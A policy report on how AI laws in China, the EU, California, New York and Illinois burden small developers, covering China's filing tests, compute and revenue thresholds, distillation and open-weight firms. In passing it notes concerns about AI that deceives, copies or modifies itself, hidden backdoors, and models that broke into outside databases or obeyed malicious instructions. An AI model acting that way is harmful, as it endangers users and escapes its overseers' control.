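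The April 2023 draft of the Measures would have required a security assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public. The final text limits this requirement to services with influence over public opinion (Library of Congress, 2023). The change may not help many startups, because the Measures don't define such influence. Sabio's guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026) treats almost any generative product open to the public as likely to need a filing, including translation tools and coding assistants. The guide comes from a company that sells market-entry services to foreign firms.

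Research and internal use are exempt from filing. If the company with the applicant-ranking software sold it in China, it would probably not have to file, because only employers' staff would use it. The EU classes the same product as high-risk. The exemption gives a Chinese startup a reason to sell businesses tools for internal use instead of launching a consumer app. But if its customers pass the generated content on to the public, someone still has to file.

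### From training data to a filing number

A company applies through its local cyberspace office, and the national regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), completes the filing. The company's main task is to write a security assessment report. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), by China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, explains how to do this. On 1 November 2025, a national standard based on that document took effect, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It keeps the main numbers from the 2024 document.

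Suppose a ten-person company in Beijing has fine-tuned an open-weight model to answer tenants' questions about their leases. It first checks its training data for 31 listed risks, including incitement to subversion and breaches of privacy. Staff read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and software scans at least a tenth of the whole set. A firm with fewer than 4,000 training examples would presumably have to read them all. Companies that fine-tune a model often can't inspect the data used to train the original.

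The company then builds a list of sensitive keywords and three sets of test questions. It uses one set to check whether the model's answers contain any of the 31 risks. Another set contains questions the model should refuse, and the third contains questions it should answer.

| Material | Suggested minimum size | Result needed | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by staff | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the listed risks | Not specified |
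| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the total | At least 98% free of the listed risks | Not specified |
| Keyword list | 10,000 words | None | Weekly |
| General test questions | 2,000, with at least 1,000 drawn for each check | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks | Monthly |
| Questions to refuse | 500, with at least 300 drawn for the test | At least 95% refused | Monthly |
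| Questions to answer | 500, with at least 300 drawn for the test | No more than 5% refused | Monthly, under the 2025 standard |

TC260 only recommended the sizes of the keyword list and question sets, so falling short of them didn't change a report's overall conclusion. TC260 also let companies use a different method if they could prove that it worked equally well. The 2025 standard moved most of the numbers into an appendix of reference methods, but the 90% pass rate remains a requirement.

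A company can do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it does its own, TC260 requires the signatures of its legal representative and the people responsible for the security and legal parts of the assessment. One person can sign in two capacities, which helps a firm whose founder is also its head of security.

Once the service is live, the company must display the model's name and filing number, screen what users type, and employ staff to monitor quality and safety. The number of monitors should match the scale of the service, so monitoring costs grow with use. The initial checks require staff to read at least 4,000 training items and 1,600 answers, however many users the service has. At an assumed one minute each, that is 93 hours of work, and long documents would take more. If the service also generates images, staff must check at least another 4,000 items from the image data.

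A small firm in China knows how many items to check and what score to reach, which is an advantage over firms in the EU, where many of the technical standards under the AI Act are still unfinished.

### Political control and safety testing

Much of this work has little to do with the kind of safety that the frontier laws in California and New York address. Eight of the 31 risks fall under "socialist core values", which covers subversion, separatism and harm to the country's image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern business misconduct such as copyright infringement, and seven concern the rights of individuals. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

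TC260 mentions the dangers that frontier laws address, but it sets no test or pass rate for them. Under one clause, providers should be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and should focus on its possible use for malware and for biological or chemical weapons. The requirements and risk list of the 2025 standard don't mention these dangers. A model could therefore pass the whole assessment without anyone checking whether it can help someone make a pathogen. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise finds that the Chinese rules concentrate on content, intellectual property and users' rights rather than on the problems of advanced AI.

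The cost of a Chinese filing is therefore a poor guide to the cost of frontier safety rules elsewhere. Some of the work would be useful in any country, such as checking for bias, protecting personal data and looking for hidden backdoors in a model. But a government that wanted only this work wouldn't need firms to update a list of banned political terms every week.

Political control also makes the engineering harder. A startup can't pass by making its model refuse every question about politics, because the model can refuse no more than 5% of the questions it should answer, and these include ones about China's political system, history, beliefs and national heroes. Its answers also have to avoid the listed risks. Training a model to do both takes more skill than blocking keywords. Large Chinese developers have already done this for their own models, which gives small firms another reason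 to use those models.

### Registration for firms that use a filed model

A company that directly uses a filed model, such as through an API, only has to register its app with the local cyberspace office. It doesn't need a separate filing with the CAC. According to Sabio, companies that develop, fine-tune or independently host a model need the full filing.

It isn't clear whether a company that downloads an open model and runs it unchanged on its own servers must make a full filing. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records, groups such companies with those that use an API. On Sabio's reading, they would have to file. The CAC's phrase about using a filed model "in some other way" could support either reading. Self-hosting frees a small firm from a supplier's prices, but having to make a full filing would remove much of the benefit of open weights.

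The choice is harder if the tenancy company fine-tunes a model, because that training on leases may be the main thing that distinguishes its chatbot from a general one. To qualify for registration, the company would have to give up the training and put its knowledge into written instructions or a database that the supplier's model can search. It would avoid the 5,600 manual checks but pay the supplier for every request, and it would have to find another model if the supplier raised its prices or withdrew the current model.

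Large providers may gain from this rule, because a firm that can't afford its own filing can become their customer instead of closing. This could concentrate the supply of models among those providers while the number of apps grows.

The effect on startups depends on how many filed models compete for their business. Many services have been filed, so a startup isn't tied to one or two suppliers, though most of these services may not sell access to other firms. Since each app has to display its model's name, a researcher could count how many apps depend on each supplier.

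### Filings and registrations by year

Filings totalled 1,245 and registrations 955 by the end of October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice of 20 November, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In the table below, the 2023 figure comes from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), the 2024 figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the 2025 figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

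| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | None reported | None reported |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 | 955 |

Registrations overtook filings in 2026. In September and October, companies completed 224 registrations and 133 filings. This is consistent with small firms choosing the cheaper route, but large companies also register apps, and the notice doesn't give the firms' sizes.

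The totals don't equal the number of firms or models either, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out. One company can file several services. Qian also found that the registry generally has one entry for a family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one. New versions rarely lead to a new filing, which keeps the recurring cost down. Under the 2025 standard, however, companies are expected to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update.

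Private companies, rather than the state, did most of the development that Qian traced. The filers include DeepSeek and Baidu, and Apple's AI service completed a filing for tablets and laptops in November 2026. Filers are concentrated in a few places. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reported in January that the city had more than 200 filed models, 30% of the national total.

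Comparing these numbers with the size of the industry doesn't show how many small firms the system keeps out. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) puts the number of companies working on large models, agents, robotics and related fields at 10,740 in June 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in the first six months of the year. The second number is about five times the first, so the two counts must use very different definitions of an AI company. Many of these firms also have no reason to file because they don't offer anything to the public.

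### What delay and help are worth to a small firm

The best available measure of a firm's burden is how long filing takes. Beijing officials say one-on-one guidance cut the average from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They also credit the guidance with helping 54 models through filing and 43 products through registration.

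For a startup that can't yet sell its product, the wait can cost more than the paperwork. If the tenancy company spends ¥30,000 a month on each of its ten employees (an invented figure), its payroll comes to ¥1.2 million over a four-month wait and ¥600,000 over a two-month one. Some of that money is still useful because the staff can keep improving the product, but unlike a large company, the startup has no income from other products while it waits.

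The Beijing figures cover the city's own programme, and officials did not compare the firms they guided with similar firms that received no guidance. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer standards or more experienced staff. A startup in a province that handles few filings might wait longer than one in Beijing.

The number of filings completed nationwide has risen. The CAC completed 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026), and almost three times as many in September and October. The backlog could still have grown if applications rose even faster. The notices list only completed filings, so they don't show how many applications the authorities rejected, or how many startups abandoned their products or switched to business customers.

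Local governments may offset some of the cost. Qian finds that they compete to attract AI firms with fiscal incentives. Even if this money is officially for something else, it helps a startup pay for its filing, though it favours firms in cities with large budgets.

A company that offers an unfiled service risks suspension as well as a fine. The Interim Measures refer to other laws for most penalties, but they also let the authorities issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend a service. Suspension would cut off all of the tenancy company's income. In 2025 the authorities ran a national campaign that began with unfiled models, and Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that local penalties have mostly concerned content and filing. By July 2026 the first phase of a newer campaign had dealt with over 14,000 AI products, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊*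 (2026). That total doesn't separate small companies' products from those of large companies or individuals.

### Labels, incident reports and human-like services

Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a visible mark, such as a line saying that AI made the image, and a hidden one in the file's metadata. The programming is mostly a fixed cost, though a firm that generates only text in a chat window has less to do than one that produces video. China's rules apply to online information services generally, while California, according to Mondaq, limits its labelling duty for AI generators to those with more than a million monthly users or visitors.

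China's September 2025 rules require most network operators to report larger cybersecurity incidents to provincial authorities within four hours, compared with 72 hours for frontier developers in New York and Illinois. A company of ten needs someone on call every night to meet that deadline. The rules cover ordinary cybersecurity incidents as well as those involving AI, so the burden doesn't come only from the filing system.

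Separate rules on human-like services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. Only one of the 133 services that completed a filing in September and October was in this category. That could mean the new rules deter firms, but two months is too short to tell.

### Does publishing weights count as a public service?

A developer that only publishes weights probably doesn't have to make a generative AI filing. The Interim Measures apply to providing a content-generation service to the public, and weights generate no content until someone runs them. The 2025 standard similarly describes a provider as someone who offers a service through an interactive interface, an API or similar means. Neither text expressly exempts publishing weights, though, and the authorities could interpret "similar means" to include it.

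Özcan and colleagues' statement that the Measures apply to open and closed models alike is best understood as referring to services built on those models. DeepSeek publishes its weights but also runs a public chatbot, which China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) lists among the filed services. Another company that downloads the weights and offers its own chatbot has to deal with the authorities itself. A university lab can thus publish a model without the cost of a filing, but a startup that turns the model into a product may have to bear that cost.

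Publishing weights can involve a different procedure, because it sends technology abroad. In October 2026, DeepSeek and MiniMax completed official registrations for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax said it had registered some recent and forthcoming models with the Commerce Ministry as technology exports. A week earlier, the government had proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models and agents.

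These controls protect national security rather than users, and the ministry says most AI technology will remain exportable. Research institutes, industry groups and leading companies assessed the draft before it was published, according to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*. Lawyers quoted there say it reflects several of the companies' concerns. A small lab had less chance to influence the list. It would gain most from the simpler procedure the ministry has promised for open-source exports, since it is less likely to have a specialist in export law.

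## Can a law exempt small developers and still cover capable models trained cheaply?

A law that exempts small firms can miss a dangerous model trained by one of them, but covering every dangerous model means some small firms must pay for testing. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the state's first bill on frontier models, warning that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of developers but still covers only models that take an enormous amount of computing to train.

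Lawmakers have four main ways to decide who must comply: by the computing that goes into a model, the developer's revenue, the cost of training, or what the model can do. The first three are fairly easy to check but are poor indicators of how dangerous a model is. Capability is a better indicator, but someone has to test models for it, including those from small firms.

### What each test measures

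The EU has a lower compute threshold for general-purpose models, in addition to its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in the three US states. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. This figure is only indicative. For example, a model above it that only transcribes speech falls outside the general-purpose rules.

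The guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The company's duties then cover only the modification. For an original that took 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning such a model on a billion tokens typically takes thousands of times less compute, so very few startups that adapt an existing model will reach the limit.

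The US laws are less clear on this. They count the compute of any fine-tuning a developer does on an earlier model, but they have no rule for an earlier model that belongs to another company. In *More on SB 53* (2025), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argues that a company can customise another developer's model without becoming a frontier developer. A reader asked under his post why the original training run wouldn't count as well. If it did, a ten-person startup would become a frontier developer by fine-tuning a downloaded model that was trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reads New York's law the way Chilson reads California's, but small firms would be safer with an explicit rule. SB 1047 had one, which covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost more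 than $10 million.

The $500 million revenue test in the three states measures what a developer can afford, and it includes income unrelated to AI. It determines how heavy a developer's duties are, not whether the developer has any.

SB 1047 used training cost instead of revenue, covering models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, similarly applied to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. IBM and Meta objected that the bill would burden small developers, as PYMNTS reported, and its sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that only companies with such training budgets would have to comply. Bores was right about who would pay directly, since a company with $100 million to spend on compute isn't small in the usual sense. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law in December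 2025 with amendments that replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Illinois copied those thresholds in SB 315.

None of the three state laws uses capability to decide who is covered. The EU partly does, because the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can consider the model's benchmark results, its size and how widely it is used, including whether at least 10,000 businesses have registered as users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a model. In the United States, a Trump administration executive order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. The order sets no compute threshold and, according to Mondaq, leaves the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency.

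### How SB 53 came to have two tiers

When the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection took up SB 53 in July 2025, the bill had no revenue test and would have applied in full to anyone who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The committee's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), says the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to add a $100 million annual revenue test to avoid overburdening startups. Anthropic had suggested the same figure in a transparency proposal nine days earlier.

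By September the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among the changes Wiener made to answer opponents. But he also closed a gap in the July amendments, which would have exempted companies below the threshold entirely. The final law gives them a lighter set of duties. As the bill changed, a company with $50 million in revenue and a model above 10²⁶ FLOP went from having every duty to having none, and then to having the lighter set.

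| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model | Basic facts about the model | Also summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' role |
| Serious incidents | Must report them | Must report them |
| False statements | None about catastrophic risk | Also none about compliance with the company's own framework |
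| Whistleblowers | No retaliation, and staff must know their rights | Also an anonymous reporting channel |
| Safety framework | No duty | Must write, publish and follow one |
| Risks from using models inside the company | No duty | Regular summaries to the state's emergency office, by default every three months |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Does not apply | Applies |

The limit on penalties in the last row weakens the lighter tier. As Gluck describes the law, California's attorney general can seek the civil penalty only from large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but doesn't risk that penalty. The whistleblower rules have their own remedies, which employees can use against frontier developers of any size.

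### DeepSeek-V3 against the thresholds

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that it said performed about as well as the leading closed models of the time. V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. The rule of thumb for training compute uses the active weights, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

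6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The rule doesn't count some of the operations, but its result fits DeepSeek's reported hardware use. Spread over 2.8 million chip-hours, the total comes to about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, which is well within what those chips can do.

| Threshold | Where it applies | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU, general-purpose models | 33 times the threshold |
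| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU, systemic risk | A third of the threshold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | California, New York and Illinois | A thirtieth of the threshold |
| 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training costs | SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act | Below both, at $5.6 million |
| $500 million in revenue | Heavier duties in the three states | Makes no difference, because the model is below 10²⁶ FLOP |

A developer that released the same model today would have only the EU's basic duties for general-purpose models, unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. If the developer had trained nothing larger, it would have no duties under the three state laws.

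Other developers have trained capable models with this little compute. Moonshot, another Chinese company, released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has 32 billion active weights, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot would have needed 52 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁵ FLOP with the same design.

DeepSeek calculated the $5.6 million itself, assuming a price of $2 per chip-hour. The figure covers one training run but not the earlier research, experiments and chip purchases needed to build a company like DeepSeek. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the American threshold, would cost about $170 million. Any company that crosses that threshold therefore has a great deal of money, even if it has no revenue. The compute threshold, rather than the revenue test, keeps ordinary startups out of these laws.

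### How many models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* is wrong to claim that no current model meets California's compute threshold because it is several orders of magnitude above existing training runs. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts put a few models above it. These are estimates, since developers rarely publish their compute, but they are very unlikely to be off by several orders of magnitude.

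Mondaq cites projections that about 30 models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As chips get cheaper, some of these will come from companies well behind the leaders. In *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Orrick expects this to bring more developers under the law and notes that SB 53 provides for a yearly review of its definitions. A fixed threshold can cover more and more models that are no longer especially powerful while missing powerful ones that took less compute.

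### Why training compute is a weakening guide to capability

Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every h months, then after t months it has fallen from C₀ to:

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the compute needed to reach a given ability halves every 16 months. OpenAI found the same figure in 2020 for image-recognition software, but progress in language models appears to be faster. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated a halving time of about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At that rate, an ability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take 10²⁵ after 27 months, compared with almost four and a half years if the halving time is 16 months. DeepSeek-V3, for example, beat the original GPT-4 on standard tests with about a sixth of the compute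 that Epoch estimates for GPT-4.

Developers also make models more capable after pretraining, the main training run. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into R1, a model that reasons at length before answering. This took about 5% more chip time and raised the score on a hard mathematics competition from 39% to 80%. SB 53 counts this extra compute, but it would barely change DeepSeek's total.

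The share of compute that developers use after pretraining has also risen. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts it at 10% to 20% of the total. When xAI launched Grok 4 in the same month, it said it had used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The total compute counted for a model under a law now depends partly on how the law treats these later stages.

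Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses while answering. A reasoning model often does better when it reasons for longer, so two customers can get different abilities from the same weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that a developer can run dozens of small models together on one task. The threshold would apply to each model's training separately, even if together they could do as much as a large one.

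Distillation is the cheapest way to make a capable model. A developer sends questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and trains a weaker model, the "student", to produce similar answers. The student learns from worked solutions instead of discovering them itself. In *s1* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

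Companies may be doing this on a far larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused its competitors DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. But even if a developer trained a model the size of V3 on all 16 million, at an assumed 1,000 tokens each, the training would use only about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is about a thousandth of the compute used in V3's original training, so it would add very little to the total counted toward a compute threshold.

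These results don't prove that a small firm can cheaply build a dangerous model. Most of them come from mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check. A student model may copy its teacher's skill on the kinds of questions in its training data and do much worse on others. It also needs a good model to start from, and the one Muennighoff and colleagues used took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Still, that is far below 10²⁶, and anyone can download such a model.

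### New York's distillation clause

Under the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million, even if it didn't reach 10²⁶ FLOP itself.

The clause would have covered fewer small firms than it seems to, because the law's duties fell only on developers that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a competitor's model would have produced a frontier model without owing any duties for it. The *s1* model would have fallen far below even the $5 million threshold. The clause mattered mainly for large developers, which often sell a cheaper "mini" version of their best model. If they made that version by distillation, they would have had to treat it as a frontier model too.

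Such a rule is also hard to enforce. A regulator would have to show that one model learned from another, and similar answers don't prove it because developers train on much of the same public text. The final law has no such rule. Gluck finds the law's definition of a frontier model identical to California's, apart from a required link to New York. A company's distilled models are outside the definition if training them takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

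### Is revenue a good reason for an exemption?

Chilson argues that exempting developers with little revenue contradicts the law's reasoning, because low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. If lawmakers believe that 10²⁶ FLOP signals danger, he says, they should want a safety framework from every developer above that line. He doesn't want startups to have more duties, though, because he considers the risks small and the law too costly for companies of every size.

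The usual defense of the exemption is that a fixed cost takes a much larger share of a small firm's money, so a law without the exemption could protect incumbents. Chilson accepts that there is a practical case for this, but it is weak for a company that can pay $170 million for a training run. Safe Superintelligence, a startup led by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained the most powerful model in the world, it would still have only the lighter duties the following year, because the test is based on past revenue. Chilson is right about such companies. Lawmakers could cover them without affecting ordinary startups by adding a test of spending or of money raised.

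A second objection to thresholds is that a small change in size brings a large change in duties. Chilson compares the revenue test to a French rule that takes effect at 50 employees and discourages firms from growing past that size. Brookings reports a similar worry, that companies might stay just below 10²⁶ FLOP or arrange their business to keep revenue under $500 million.

The added cost of crossing the revenue threshold is probably too small to change companies' behavior much. Even Rinehart's highest estimate of the paperwork cost under the stricter first version of the RAISE Act is about 0.14% of revenue for a company at the threshold. No sensible company would turn away customers to avoid that, although Illinois's yearly audits will add to the cost from 2028. Splitting the company wouldn't help either, because affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold. Chilson notes that around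 9,100 US companies, including banks and retailers, have sales above $500 million. They have duties only if they train a frontier model themselves, and he expects nearly all of them to license one instead.

The compute cliff is a bigger problem. A developer that stops just below the threshold, at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, gives up little capability and avoids every duty. It may not even have to stop, because developers can dispute which compute counts toward the total. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether the total includes the compute that one model uses to write training data for another, or the compute lost when a run fails and restarts. States could answer differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in Illinois but not in California. Detailed counting rules would reduce this problem, but regulators would have to keep updating them and audit training records to enforce them.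 Developers would also have little reason to manipulate the count if the duty were light, such as a short transparency report.

### An exemption that lawmakers call provisional

The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require new legislation. Chilson advises firms that rely on the revenue exemption to plan for losing it. The uncertainty burdens startups, because investors can't assume that a startup's duties will stay light.

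Lawmakers can reply that it makes sense to start with the largest developers and extend the law when evidence supports it. John Bailey supports the general approach in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), arguing that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) likewise describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and it treats which companies to cover as one of the choices California still has to make. It also notes that some dangers are no longer hypothetical, since models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and broken into outside databases.

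But the evidence collected under the law comes almost entirely from developers that train models above 10²⁶ FLOP. The law encourages them to report serious incidents involving their smaller models but doesn't require it, and developers that stay below that threshold have no reporting duty at all. Lawmakers could therefore learn a lot about the largest companies and very little about the cheaply trained models that might justify changing the law. The July 2025 version of the bill partly addressed this by requiring the attorney general to report promptly to the legislature, with a plan, after finding that less wealthy developers could create substantial catastrophic risk. Under the final law, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions once a year and can recommend changes, including a test based on capability. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature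 can adopt them.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that a law should cover any company that spends more than a set amount on advanced AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as an illustration. This spending threshold would replace the search for a better way to identify dangerous models. The company's duties would extend to its whole operation, including its security, staff vetting and the models it uses internally.

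Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking. US regulators supervise many financial firms as institutions because their products change quickly, and a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. A medicine, by contrast, doesn't become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so approving each product makes sense. They think frontier AI is more like banking. For instance, a developer might let someone steal the method behind a powerful model, and no rule about the model's properties would prevent that. Company spending also changes more slowly than training methods, so lawmakers would have to revise a spending threshold less often.

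Their proposal is better than a revenue test at identifying who has the resources to comply. It would cover a startup that spends $1 billion of investors' money before earning anything, and would clearly exempt ordinary small firms. It would also remove the incentive to stop training just short of a compute limit. But companies could argue over which expenses count as AI research.

But a company-based rule deliberately leaves out cheap models. If a company with a budget of $50 million trained a dangerous model, the law wouldn't apply. The best defence of the rule is that new dangers will probably appear first in the most expensive models, so supervising their developers gives everyone else a warning. The warning helps only if governments act on it before the first cheap copy appears. At the eight-month halving time, the compute needed falls tenfold in a little over two years, and distillation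 could shorten this to months. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that company-based rules should be the only ones, and covering cheap models requires others.

### Testing every capable model

The most direct solution is to test any model that might be dangerous, whoever made it. This would cover a cheaply trained model from a small company, but the law would need a way to choose which models to test. Running a full set of biological, cyber and autonomy tests on every new model would be very expensive, and most models plainly don't need them.

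Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if duties began when a developer discovered a dangerous ability, developers would have a reason not to look for one. They also note that researchers disagree about which abilities are dangerous and how to measure them, and that a model's abilities are hardest to judge during training, when some risks may already arise. If an outside body ran a standard test on every model in a certain range, developers couldn't avoid the duties by staying ignorant, so the incentive problem would be much smaller, but the measurement problem would remain.

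The experts whom Newsom appointed after his veto concluded that compute works best as a first filter that easily identifies developers who may need a closer look. LawAI, a legal research institute, also recommended to them that lawmakers combine compute thresholds with capability tests, exemptions and tiered duties. A law could set the filter much lower than today, for example at 10²⁴ FLOP, and ask developers above it only to register the model and give a public body access. The body would run a short set of tests, and a developer would face heavier duties only if its model did well on the tests for dangerous capabilities. Such a law would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2.

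The government can pay for these tests instead of the developer. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models and found that they performed worse than leading American models and were more likely to obey malicious instructions. If the government pays for the first round, a small company spends little unless its model turns out to be dangerous. An exemption would then be hard to defend, though the company might still need public money to meet its duties.

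This approach would still miss some models. Regulators might never learn of a student model distilled in half an hour, and a test before release can't show what other people will later add to a model. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP would also need to be lowered as training became more efficient, and each reduction would cover more small firms, including many with harmless models.

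## Are open-weight developers small developers?

Some are, but several of the world's largest companies also publish model weights. Developers have made 151,448 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on the download platform Hugging Face, 2.6 times the number for Meta's models, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. The table sorts well-known developers by size and openness. Revenue figures are for 2024 or the nearest financial year, and most of these companies have grown since.

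| | Publishes weights | Keeps weights private |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Alphabet's Google, Gemma models ($350 billion revenue); Meta, Llama ($165 billion); Alibaba, Qwen ($137 billion); Nvidia, Nemotron ($130 billion); Xiaomi, MiMo ($51 billion); OpenAI, gpt-oss (valued at nearly $1 trillion) | Anthropic, Claude (valued at nearly $1 trillion); OpenAI's main GPT models; Google's Gemini |
| Small or mid-sized | Mistral (raised €1.7 billion in 2025); Moonshot, Kimi (Alibaba among its investors); DeepSeek (funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer); Allen Institute for AI, OLMo (non-profit, $152 million from the US government and Nvidia in 2025); EleutherAI, Pythia (non-profit) | Safe Superintelligence ($5 billion from Nvidia in 2026); Midjourney, image generator (no outside investors) |

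The two valuations come from Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*, a repost of a CNBC report. OpenAI and Google are in both columns because they publish some models and keep their best ones private. A company can also build a closed model from an open one. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its proprietary model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

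Several companies in the bottom row are small only by some measures. Safe Superintelligence has few employees and no product, but Nvidia's investment gives it access to ten times more computing power than before, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). DeepSeek had fewer than 200 staff when its models became famous in early 2025, but High-Flyer, the hedge fund that funded it, reportedly managed about $8 billion for its clients.

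The same company can also count as small under one law but not another. In the EU, a firm that is 25% to 50% owned by another company has to add that percentage of the owner's staff and turnover to its own. Alibaba reported a stake of about 36% in Moonshot in 2024. If Alibaba still held that much, Moonshot would have to count nearly 45,000 of Alibaba's employees and couldn't qualify as an SME. New York combines revenue only for companies under common control, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. A 36% stake doesn't necessarily give Alibaba control, so Moonshot might count as small there. DeepSeek would probably have to include High-Flyer's revenue under New York's rule, since Liang Wenfeng controls both.

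### Too little money or too little control

Small firms complain that they lack money and staff, while open-weight developers complain that they can't control a model after its release. Suppose a law requires every developer to write a safety framework and cut off customers who misuse its model. Midjourney could close an account in minutes but might have to hire someone to write the framework. Meta has plenty of people to write one but can't cut off someone who has downloaded Llama. Anthropic would struggle with neither duty, while EleutherAI would struggle with both because it is small and releases its models' weights.

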